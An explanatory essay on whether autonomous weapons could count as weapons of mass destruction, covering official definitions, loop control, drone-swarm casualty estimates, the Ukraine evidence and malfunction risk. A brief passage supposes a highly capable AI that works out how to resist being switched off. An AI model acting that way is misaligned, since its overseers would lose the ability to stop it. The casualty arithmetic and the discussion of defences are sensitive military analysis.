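# Could autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction, and does their lethality depend on who wields them?

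## What is an autonomous weapon, and what makes a weapon one of mass destruction?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Critics call them "killer robots". Diplomats have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts particular conventional arms, and its member states decide by consensus. A weapon of mass destruction (WMD), in UN usage, is a nuclear, radiological, or lethal chemical or biological weapon, or any future weapon that is comparably destructive.

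Armed robots are not on that list. Some critics argue that they could eventually belong on it, while others reply that a weapon is only as lethal as the person who uses it. They disagree partly about the machines and partly about definitions, because "autonomous weapon" and "weapon of mass destruction" each have several official definitions that differ widely.

### The test for autonomy

Most discussions start from the US Department of Defense's definition. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The first version of the directive, from 2012, had "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the 2023 version drops "human". Its glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the two wordings mean the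 same thing.

The department defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. So a soldier who fires a missile at one tank in a column has selected the target, even if the missile steers itself there. If the same soldier sends a drone over a valley to hit any tank of a certain model, the soldier has only described a class of targets. The drone selects which tank to hit, so it is autonomous. Both attacks follow a human order, so a weapon can be autonomous under this definition even when it acts on orders, though people often picture autonomous weapons as acting without them.

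It does not require artificial intelligence either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress, the categories depend on the human operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is, so an old radar-guided gun can meet the test even if a very advanced drone does not. The department explicitly excludes land mines, although they seem to meet the test because nobody chooses who steps on them. It also excludes cyber weapons, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

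Other governments have used much narrower definitions. France has reserved the term for a weapon that can change its own rules of operation, and the British Ministry of Defence for a system that can decide on a course of action without human oversight. There may be no autonomous weapons by those definitions, though navies have had weapons that meet the American one for decades. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. The group of government experts that meets under the CCW has since settled, in September 2026, on a description close to the American one, which covers weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating them. The American text may also change, because the White House ordered an update within 90 days in its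 *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists more often talk about "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. The Congressional Research Service matches the department's categories to three positions a human can take in that cycle.

A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The department calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. For example, a soldier locks a Javelin anti-tank missile on to one vehicle, fires, and takes cover while the missile homes in.

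With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-guided gun for shooting down incoming missiles, can work this way because there is no time to approve each burst when a missile is seconds from the ship. The directive counts such a system as autonomous. It requires senior-level review of most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but exempts supervised defences like this one if they fire only at objects, not people.

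When a human is out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after launch. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. The Harpy searches for enemy radars and attacks one when it detects the signal.

The boundaries between these positions are not always clear. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on AI weapons, treats the difference between having a human on the loop and having one out of it as one of degree. It places a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set area out of the loop, even though the commander who turned it on can also turn it off, because a human is so much less able than the machine to monitor and react. It places Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence there for the same reason. It puts a self-aiming rifle, which fires only at a target that a person has picked, on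 the loop, but the Congressional Research Service's scheme would put that rifle in the loop.

An assurance that a human is "in the loop" therefore means little unless we know what the human decides. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on a revision of US targeting doctrine, in a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official gave Bloomberg such an assurance, saying that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine describes that as current practice, but it also anticipates systems in which AI starts the action and humans monitor it, and leaves open the possibility that the speed of future war will require complete autonomy.

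### Drones, guidance and swarms

Most of the armed drones in the news are remotely piloted, not autonomous. A person at a distance chooses the target and carries out the attack, usually through an onboard camera. These drones can still be terrifying. Ukrainian civilians have described feeling hunted by drones on their way to the shops or to school, and according to current reporting, people control those drones.

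Terminal guidance is harder to classify. This software steers a drone on to its target in the last stretch of flight, usually after a human has chosen the target, so that the attack can succeed even if the radio link drops. The directive lists it under semi-autonomous weapons, provided the operator decides what to attack. But a bystander cannot tell whether a pilot or the drone itself chose the target, because that choice was made earlier, over a control link or in software.

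A drone swarm is a group of many drones that share information and coordinate towards a common aim. A thousand drones with a thousand separate pilots are not a swarm in this sense. Coordination and target selection are separate abilities. A swarm could arrange its own flight paths but attack only targets that an operator has marked, while a lone Harpy selects its own target without any coordination. Arguments about mass killing usually concern large numbers of weapons with both abilities.

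Some software recommends targets to commanders but does not fire at anything. It may greatly influence who dies, but it is not a weapon under any of these definitions.

### Has a fully autonomous weapon killed anyone?

Autonomous weapons may already have attacked people, but nobody has shown this publicly. The best-known claim comes from a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo there. The panel said that when forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated in 2020, the troops and their supply convoys were hunted down and attacked by either uncrewed combat aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, without specifying which. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

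The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 killed anybody, though many newspapers took its account to describe the first killing by a robot acting alone. The "or" in the panel's text leaves open which weapon attacked whom. The drone's ability to attack without a data link also doesn't establish that anyone used it that way that day. The manufacturer, STM, said afterwards that the drone cannot select a target and strike unless an operator presses the button, though STM had an interest in saying so.

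Later claims have come from the war in Ukraine. In June 2026 New Scientist reported a claim by a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry that ten drones with no human oversight had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers two years earlier. This claim also lacks independent confirmation, and drone makers have an interest in being seen as first.

In November 2026, when the CCW states met in Geneva, press reports in the same week gave opposite answers on whether fully autonomous weapons were already in use. *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, said that Russia "has reportedly used fully autonomous drones to deadly effect" in Ukraine. *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, in International Business Times UK, relayed a report from the German agency DPA citing experts who said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in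 use. These reports can be reconciled, because "reportedly" marks an allegation and "no evidence" may mean only that nobody has proved one. The answer also depends on the meaning of "fully", since some experts would count Phalanx and Harpy, which have been in service for many years, and others would not.

Proof would probably have to come from the drone's software or its mission records, which armies do not publish. Someone has probably used a weapon of this kind against people by now, though few deaths seem to have been specifically alleged. A confirmed case would matter a good deal to lawyers, but it would provide little evidence about whether such weapons could kill in very large numbers.

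### What counts as mass destruction

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" predates the atomic bomb. Cosmo Gordon Lang, the Archbishop of Canterbury, used it in 1937 with the bombing of Guernica in mind, where aircraft had dropped ordinary explosives and incendiaries. After Hiroshima the meaning narrowed. In August 1948 the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments listed the weapons outside its remit: atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons listed. The General Assembly reaffirmed this wording in resolution 32/84-B of December 1977.

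An autonomous weapon with an ordinary explosive charge could count as a weapon of mass destruction only under that last clause. It is unclear how destructive the weapon would have to be. To match the atomic bomb, it would need to kill tens of thousands of people at once. But the words "other weapons" also allow a comparison with poison gas, and gas attacks have often killed far fewer.

American criminal law defines the term much more broadly. Section 2332a of Title 18 of the US Code covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as well as any "destructive device", a category that includes ordinary bombs, grenades and mines. This is why the FBI could describe a home-made pressure-cooker bomb as a weapon of mass destruction in its 2013 complaint against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber, although the attack killed three people. A single drone carrying a grenade would very likely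 qualify too if a criminal used it. The definition is useful to prosecutors, but it is too broad to help anyone decide whether autonomous weapons belong in the same category as nuclear weapons.

In *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, Seth Carus of the US National Defense University found about twenty definitions of the term within the US government alone. Some list types of weapons, and only some of those lists include high explosives. Others go by effect, so anything that can kill enough people would count. Two officials who agree on all the facts about a drone swarm can therefore disagree about whether it is a WMD.

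### Three tests

One test for a weapon of mass destruction is whether it is nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological. This test is the easiest to apply but the least informative about a new technology, because a list drawn up in 1948 could hardly have included it.

A second test is how many people the weapon can kill as a result of one decision by one person or a small group. Total deaths are a less useful measure, because rifles and other small arms have killed far more people since 1945 than all the weapons on the UN list together. Nobody calls a rifle a weapon of mass destruction, because each one needs a person to aim it, and killing on the scale of a war takes thousands of such people. A weapon can also be on the list because of its type and still kill few people in a particular attack. The nerve agent sarin is on the list, but the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer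 than twenty people.

The third test is whether the weapon's user can spare civilians. The UN wording does not mention this test, but much of the horror that the listed weapons inspire comes from their failure to meet it. The law of war's rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. A person with a rifle can choose to follow that rule, but nobody can confine the effects of a nuclear explosion over a city, or of a cloud of gas once released, to military targets.

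Whether autonomous weapons pass the third test is disputed. The US government has argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR during the Geneva meeting that such systems do not understand context as people do, and that the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high". Even a weapon that passed the test could do harm, because a machine that can tell one group of people from another can be used to target that group as well as to spare it.

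| Weapon | On the UN list by type? | Deaths that one decision can cause | Can it spare civilians? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | Yes | Tens of thousands to a million or more | No, if used on a city |
| Nerve agent | Yes | From a handful to thousands | Hardly, once released |
| Rifle | No | One per shot, dozens for a lone gunman | Yes, if the shooter chooses |
| Drone swarm with ordinary explosives | No | Depends on how many drones reach a target | Disputed |

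The swarm fails the test of type outright, so any case for calling it a WMD has to rest on the other two tests. People who argue about those tests usually make one of three claims.

The runaway claim is that autonomous weapons would attack in ways nobody ordered and cause mass death before anyone could stop them.

The scalability claim assumes that autonomous weapons obey their users. Because no human has to guide each attack, a few people could launch any number of these weapons and kill on a scale that used to require an army.

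The operator argument is that a weapon is only as lethal as the person who uses it. On this view, an autonomous weapon is a tool that carries out its orders precisely, so it poses no special danger in itself, and its lethality depends on who gives the orders.

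## How many people could autonomous weapons kill?

Autonomous weapons could kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb if someone launched hundreds of thousands of them at an unprepared city. Against good defences, killing that many people might take tens of millions of weapons. There is no public record of anyone launching even a hundred weapons that choose their own human targets, so the claim that attacks could reach this scale is a forecast. Its best-known defender is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has campaigned for a treaty against these weapons since the mid-2010s.

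### One pilot per drone

In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) calls a weapon system scalable if its users can increase its impact just by having lots more of it. Rifles are not scalable in this sense, because a million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers, and supporting those soldiers takes something like a whole nation-state. He argues that a million autonomous weapons would need "just a few people to acquire and program them".

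Remotely piloted drones are more like rifles, because the number of people operating them limits how many can be used at once. If each pilot flies one drone at a time, a group with fifty pilots can carry out fifty attacks at once, even if it has ten thousand drones in a warehouse. The pilots can go back for more drones, but by then the people they are attacking will have taken cover.

Russell accepts that autonomy therefore adds little to a small attack. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said that anyone using a few dozen drones may as well have human pilots, who were more effective for the time being. Only an attacker who wants to use tens of thousands of drones has to do without pilots. He compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each customer.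 Google adds capacity by buying more hardware.

Without pilots, then, the limit on an attack is the number of weapons the attackers can obtain, prepare and launch. Preparing them still takes people. TerrorWonk (2017), a blog on terrorism, objected that unpacking a million drones takes time, space and staff, and that every extra helper is another person who might get caught. If each drone took one minute to prepare, a million would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. Ten people could do it in a year if they went undetected. A government could automate much of the work, but then the attack would depend on a factory and its employees.

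This weakens Russell's claim about "few people" but doesn't refute it. A nuclear strike also depends on the thousands of people who built and maintained the weapon, yet we still say that one leader can order it. The number of people who did the earlier work doesn't matter much if we are counting the deaths that can follow from a single decision, but it matters a great deal if we are asking whether a small criminal group could carry out every step alone.

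The comparison with Kalashnikovs also makes autonomous weapons look more novel than they are. On one night in March 1945, about 300 American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo with conventional incendiary bombs. The raid took a few thousand airmen rather than a million soldiers. A drone that flies to preset coordinates needs no pilot, though a human has chosen its target. Autonomy would let an attacker without an air force find and kill individual people as they move around, without burning down the city.

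### "Slaughterbots" and the casualty threshold

Russell found that officials kept confusing his argument with the runaway claim. He told Crowder that a very senior US defence official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer system in the *Terminator* films. Russell was instead warning that these weapons could cause mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

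Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, made *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes. They released it in November 2017 and showed it at the CCW talks in Geneva. In the film, an arms company's chief executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge, and says $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city. Unknown attackers later use the drones to kill politicians and students. The drones were computer graphics, but many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real.

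The $25 million is fictional, but we can compare it with real prices. If half a city means half a million people, the film's price is $50 per death. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, puts the cheap attack drones used in current wars at about $500 each. At that price, $25 million buys 50,000 drones. If one in ten killed one person, 5,000 people would die. That would be among the worst terrorist attacks in history, but a hundredth of the deaths the salesman promised. Prices may fall, but autonomous drones also need sensors and computing that piloted ones don't.

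Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who studies drone swarms and terrorism, took up Russell's claim in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a paper for the US Air Force. He concluded that armed, fully autonomous swarms do qualify, partly because he thinks they cannot adequately tell civilians from soldiers and partly because of how many people they could kill. He explained the second reason in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, arguing that any casualty threshold for "mass destruction" is arbitrary, whether one thousand, two thousand or another number, and that a swarm can pass it by adding drones. As evidence that adding drones is easy, he cited the chip-maker Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016, 300 in 2017 and 2,018 in 2018. He wrote that if all 2,018 had carried bombs, they could certainly have caused mass casualties.

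Intel's displays are weaker evidence than they look, because display drones follow routes that people have computed beforehand. Kallenborn's own study classes them as "drones en masse" rather than a swarm, since they do not communicate and adjust to one another. Chinese companies have since flown more than ten thousand drones at once. Such displays show that thousands of drones can avoid colliding in an empty sky when nobody is resisting, but searching a city for people is much harder. The study calls autonomous communication between drones "a significant technical challenge", especially for groups that are not states.

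By the threshold argument alone, a million rifles would also count as a weapon of mass destruction, since they would pass any threshold. Kallenborn therefore needs Russell's premise that drones, unlike rifles, can grow in number without more people to operate them. He is more careful about the likely harm than his headline suggests. He says it depends heavily on context, including defences, and that nuclear weapons would probably remain the more reliable deterrent.

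Estimates of the possible death toll have varied with the number of drones the writer imagines. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh, in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, warned of micro-robots that could anonymously kill thousands. In a later essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell describes someone killing a million people by typing a command and pressing "return". He is surely right that a weapon capable of this would be a weapon of mass destruction. But neither number comes from an estimate of how many drones would reach a victim.

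### A worked example

A simple formula makes the missing steps visible:

deaths = drones launched × share that arrive × share of those that find a person × share of those that kill

The numbers in this table are invented, and they do not describe any real weapon or city.

| Hypothetical case | Launched | Arrive | Find a person | Kill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared city | 10,000 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 1,000 |
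| Unprepared city, near-perfect drones | 10,000 | 90% | 80% | 90% | About 6,500 |
| Strong defences | 10,000 | 5% | 40% | 50% | 100 |
| Strong defences, people under cover | 10,000 | 5% | 4% | 50% | 10 |
| Unprepared city, a million drones | 1,000,000 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 100,000 |
| Strong defences, people under cover, a million drones | 1,000,000 | 5% | 4% | 50% | 1,000 |

In the first case, one drone in ten kills somebody. Better engineering can raise that at most tenfold, because none of the three shares can exceed 100%. Defences and shelter can lower it by a much larger factor, and in the fourth case only one drone in a thousand kills somebody. The number launched is the only factor without a fixed ceiling, which is why Russell's argument depends so heavily on it.

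He is also right that the drones need not be very reliable. He told Crowder that even 50% reliability would be fine, and in Issues in Science and Technology he suggested that an attacker worried about failure could send three weapons instead of one. If each works 80% of the time and they fail independently, at least one of the three will work more than 99% of the time. But drones of the same model running the same software often fail for the same reason. For example, a net that stops one will probably stop the other two.

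The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 70,000 people at once, and perhaps 140,000 by the end of 1945. Killing 70,000 people would take 700,000 drones at one death per ten drones, or 70 million at one death per thousand. The Tokyo sarin attack killed about thirteen people, which would take 130 drones at the higher rate or 13,000 at the lower. A drone attack could therefore kill more people than a real attack with a weapon on the UN's list of weapons of mass destruction, and still kill thousands of times fewer than an atomic bomb.

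The formula treats the shares as fixed, but in a real attack they would change with the number of drones. A very large attack might exhaust the defenders' ammunition, so that a greater share of the drones got through. It would also send people indoors within minutes, and uncoordinated drones would be wasted on the same victims. The formula also leaves out indirect deaths, such as those of injured people whom ambulances could not reach. It can estimate the death toll only to an order of magnitude.

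Russell thinks the lack of a fixed attack size is itself dangerous. He argues that a conflict fought with autonomous weapons could climb from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line, whereas the first use of a nuclear bomb is unmistakable. That seems plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to launch a million weapons at once.

### Range, shelter and defences

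The main published exchange on *Slaughterbots* took place in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opened it in December 2017. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda and "very much science fiction". As Mind Matters (2018) quotes him, the film assumes that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there is no effective defence, that governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He said these assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

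Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, all of the Future of Life Institute. They stood by the scalability claim, saying that they and many other specialists still found it "plausible". Scharre could have agreed that it was plausible while still denying that the film showed a likely future.

The two sides differed most on defences. Scharre said that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or trap small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell had told Crowder a few weeks earlier that he knew of no effective countermeasure. He doubted that the Navy's laser, which could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time, would help against a very large swarm. When Crowder suggested sending up defensive swarms, Russell answered that they would have to be waiting almost everywhere someone might attack.

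The war in Ukraine has since given each of them some support. Both armies jam drones, shoot them down and hang nets over roads, and most small attack drones fail, so defences plainly work. But they work where an army has spent years putting them up. Few cities far from a front line have any such protection, so Russell's point about coverage still stands. Autonomy also weakens the most common defence, jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Choussat points out that a drone making all its decisions on board has no such link to cut. It may still rely on satellite navigation, which defenders can also jam, and autonomy does not help it get through a wall.

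The range of small drones limits the death toll even where there are no defences. One forum critic of the scalability claim wrote in 2020 that the cheapest micro-drones could fly only about 100 metres. In a dense city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, about 300 people live within 100 metres of a given point, and about 30,000 live within one kilometre. Most of them will be indoors or in vehicles, and the rest will run for cover once the attack starts. An attacker can cover more ground by launching from many places, but that takes more coordination and some of the manpower that removing the pilots was supposed to save.

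A supporter of a ban replied that this analysis was speculative, and that it allowed for better defences but little progress in the weapons. The complaint was fair, since piloted drones in Ukraine now fly tens of kilometres. But they are much larger than the film's drones, which makes them more expensive, easier to see and unable to get through a half-open window. Nobody has publicly shown a drone that is tiny, cheap, long-ranged and hard to stop all at once, as the film's was.

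### Does existing technology already suffice?

In July 2026, Choussat argued in the online magazine *AI Frontiers* that the technology for drone weapons of mass destruction already exists, or very nearly does. He points to small airframes, software that tracks people, and reconnaissance drones that can explore the inside of a building on their own. He thinks the remaining work is mostly to combine these abilities in a small, cheap drone.

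His best argument is that attacking civilians in a city is easier for a drone than fighting on a battlefield. He concedes that people still fly most of the small drones in Ukraine and that software usually takes over only for the last part of the flight. He attributes this to the demands of the front line, where a drone has to tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage and damage armoured vehicles. An attacker who doesn't care which civilians die doesn't need a drone that can do any of this. The continued use of pilots in Ukraine is therefore weaker evidence against the scalability claim than it first appears.

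But demonstrating each ability separately does not show that one weapon can combine them. Choussat says the drones that explore buildings typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, and his much lower price for a disposable version is a projection. He also says energy is the main limit on drones this small. Russell estimated in 2017 that a wartime crash programme could produce the film's weapon in less than two years. Almost nine years later, nobody has publicly demonstrated one. We can't tell from this whether the engineering is harder than expected or, as Choussat argues, governments have had little reason to build it.

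Choussat also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, under the bolder title *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, and readers there raised practical objections. Several said that such a complicated weapon would need repeated testing, which is hard to do in secret. Others doubted that anyone who simply wanted to kill at random would choose such a difficult method. One pointed out that assembling a large drone fleet is a visible industrial effort, which a weak state could manage much more easily than a lone attacker.

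Choussat agreed that terrorists would not be the first to have these weapons. He expects large militaries to make them cheap and standardised, after which others could buy or smuggle them. He also thinks a state might want them as a deterrent, because they could threaten far more people than the same weight of ordinary explosives. These replies make his forecast more believable, but they also change it, because if large militaries have to mass-produce the weapon first, existing technology is not yet enough for a small group.

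The essay makes a good case that a determined state could build a crude autonomous weapon for use against people within a few years, but a much weaker case that anyone could soon launch a hundred thousand of them and have most of them work.

### What massed drone attacks have done

The closest real example Kallenborn could find in 2020 was an attack on a Russian military base in Syria in January 2018. According to his Modern War Institute article, Syrian rebels launched ten crude drones at once. Russia said it had defeated them, while a group called the Free Alawite Movement claimed the drones had destroyed an air-defence missile launcher worth $400 million. Kallenborn found little evidence either way and noted that both had reasons to lie. Russia's defence ministry said the drones had flown to preset coordinates. If so, the attackers had chosen the targets beforehand, and the drones were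 neither autonomous weapons nor a swarm.

Operation Spiderweb was far more effective. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled close to them. WIRED's *The US Must Stop Underestimating Drone Warfare* puts the damage at 10 percent of Russia's bombers, though Ukraine claimed more. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, and took more than a year and a half to prepare. Ukrainian officials said software could steer a drone if it lost its signal, which is terminal guidance on to a target that people had chosen. The operation shows how much damage a few cheap drones can do to expensive aircraft parked in the open. It also fits Russell's account of the limit, since every drone needed a pilot.

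Much larger attacks have killed few people. On the night of 6–7 September 2025, Ukraine's air force counted 810 Russian drones, including decoys, and said it had shot down or jammed 747. Fewer than ten people died, although most of the drones carried far more explosive than a palm-sized one could. But they were flying to fixed targets at night, against one of the world's most experienced air defences, so drones that hunted people in an undefended city might well be deadlier.

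Drones kill far more people at the front. Commanders quoted in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attribute up to 70 to 80 percent of the war's casualties to them. Production is already on the scale Russell imagined. Daily Maverick's *Autonomous weapons, agentic AI and the future of prompt warfare* (2026) cites a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that Ukraine was making about 4.5 million drones a year by 2025, with a target of seven million for 2026.

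Hit rates are less certain. Choussat says 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, though the LessWrong version of his essay applies the figure to drones in general. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the place and the pilot's skill.

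These figures allow a rough check on the worked example. British officials estimated that Russia had about 400,000 soldiers killed or wounded in 2025. If drones caused three-quarters of those casualties, and Ukraine used about as many drones as it made, it used around fifteen for each soldier killed or wounded. Every hundred drones would probably have killed one or two soldiers. This estimate is very crude, because many of the drones only carried cameras and many others attacked vehicles. Soldiers also hide better than civilians. Still, the estimate falls between the table's best and worst cases for the defenders. At that rate, it would take several million drones to kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb did.

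Almost all of those drones had pilots, so although Ukraine has shown that a country can make millions of drones, it hasn't shown that a few people can use that many. The coordinated groups reported so far are much smaller. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in combat more than a hundred times, usually with three drones and at most eight. The company had tested it with up to 25. Humans still authorised the strikes. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that one soldier had supervised more than 200 drones in a trial, but the drones didn't have to fight an enemy or search a city.

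## Could autonomous weapons go on killing when no one has ordered it?

An autonomous weapon could attack people nobody meant it to attack, and keep attacking until someone stopped it or it ran out of ammunition or fuel. The best-known malfunctions of automated guns and military robots have each killed nine people or fewer. To kill as many as a weapon of mass destruction can, a fault would probably have to affect thousands of armed weapons at once, while they were near a great many people.

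### Who makes the runaway claim?

The idea of robots killing in a frenzy seems to come from headlines and films. No named expert or campaign group appears to have defended it in those terms. The language is typical of news stories such as The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), about a gun accident in South Africa, whose subheading includes the word "berserker". A more sober example is Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*, which describes machines that "could choose to mass bomb a busy town square in minutes". *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, suggests that people are tempted to fall back on science fiction because few of them agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

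Campaigners, like Russell, mostly warn of dangers other than weapons killing without orders. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, warns that they would be vulnerable to technical failures and, separately, that they could be a cheap means of mass destruction.

The serious versions of the runaway claim are about control. The Blaze's *Terrorists will launch attacks with killer robots experts warn* (2017) quotes Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield and a spokesman for the campaign. He fears that a war could start by accident within seconds and that "a lot of people die before anybody stops it". In July 2017 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that robots should not decide whether to take a human life, and warned against unleashing on humanity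 "a set of robots that we don't know how to control".

The CCW's group of government experts used a similar phrase in 2018. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) quotes the group's call for measures to prevent indiscriminate harm caused by "a breakaway from human control". The passage comes from an annex that summarises the delegations' discussion, so it records a concern, not a joint finding that such a breakaway is likely.

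In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to ban "unpredictable" autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that never malfunctions could still fall under the proposed ban if its users could not tell beforehand what it would attack.

None of these warnings comes with an estimate of how many people would die.

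### Faults, not rage

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy, lists "robots gone wild" among the risks. Its list of advantages includes robots' lack of the emotions, adrenaline and stress that lead some soldiers to commit atrocities. The two points are compatible because a machine without emotions can still malfunction.

Rage is a poor model for such a malfunction because an enraged soldier wants to kill and may look for new ways of doing it, while a faulty weapon has no desires. The soldier does tire, and his comrades may restrain him. The weapon doesn't tire, but it only repeats the same procedure on the wrong input, so cutting its power or correcting the input will usually end the attack. A highly capable AI that worked out how to resist being switched off would be a different problem. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American defence research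 organisation CNA, recommends discussing general AI separately from the narrow kind because their risks and timelines differ.

A software error is the simplest way for a weapon to go wrong. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, cites studies that found an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code. Rigorous testing has sometimes reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

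Most such errors are harmless, and many of the serious ones make a machine stop working. When eight American F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The aircraft were in danger of crashing, but they didn't attack anybody. For a weapon to kill the wrong people, its sensors, steering and trigger must all work well enough to complete an attack. The most dangerous fault may therefore be one that makes an otherwise working weapon misidentify a friendly aircraft or a civilian as an enemy.

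The F-22 incident also shows how one error can affect every copy of a machine at once. Scharre thinks this is an important difference between autonomous weapons and soldiers. Thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time, but machines running identical software may well do so.

Suppose an army launches ten thousand drones, and each has a one in ten thousand chance of attacking the wrong people. If the faults are independent, about one drone will do so on a typical launch. If all the drones share one fault with a single trigger, such as a date, usually none will, but on one launch in ten thousand they all will. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the shared fault makes a failure of the whole fleet likely enough to worry about. A long run of successful launches would be little evidence that the fleet has no such fault.

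### How much can a weapon do before someone stops it?

Scharre, who later dismissed *Slaughterbots* as science fiction, has probably made the most careful case for taking runaway weapons seriously. His main concept is damage potential, the damage a failing system could do before a human could correct it. This depends on the size of the warhead, the kind of target, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people need to notice the problem and step in.

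He illustrates this with four weapons that hunt enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical. He assumes that all four use the same sensor and software, and that they all start to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who selects each target? | Time in the air | Wrong targets before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Operator | About four and a half minutes | One |
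| Harpy loitering munition | Weapon | More than two and a half hours | One for each Harpy already launched |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | Operator | Hours | One |
| Drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | Weapon | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles for |

The fault is the same in every row, so the difference in damage comes entirely from how the weapon is designed and used. A drone that rarely fails could therefore be riskier than a missile that fails more often.

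A human supervisor helps only if there is time to act. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open, because the light that should have shown this had also failed. Someone watching hundreds of drones over a poor radio link might do worse than those trained operators, who were watching a machine that stayed in one place.

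The risk also depends on what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operators. Scharre distinguishes three designs. A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved. A fail-dangerous weapon may also shoot back in self-defence, and a fail-deadly weapon goes on selecting new targets by itself. If jamming cuts the link to a fail-deadly weapon, nobody can call it off. Today's supervised defences, which more than 30 countries had by 2016, carry less risk because their crews are on the same ship or base and can disable them by hand.

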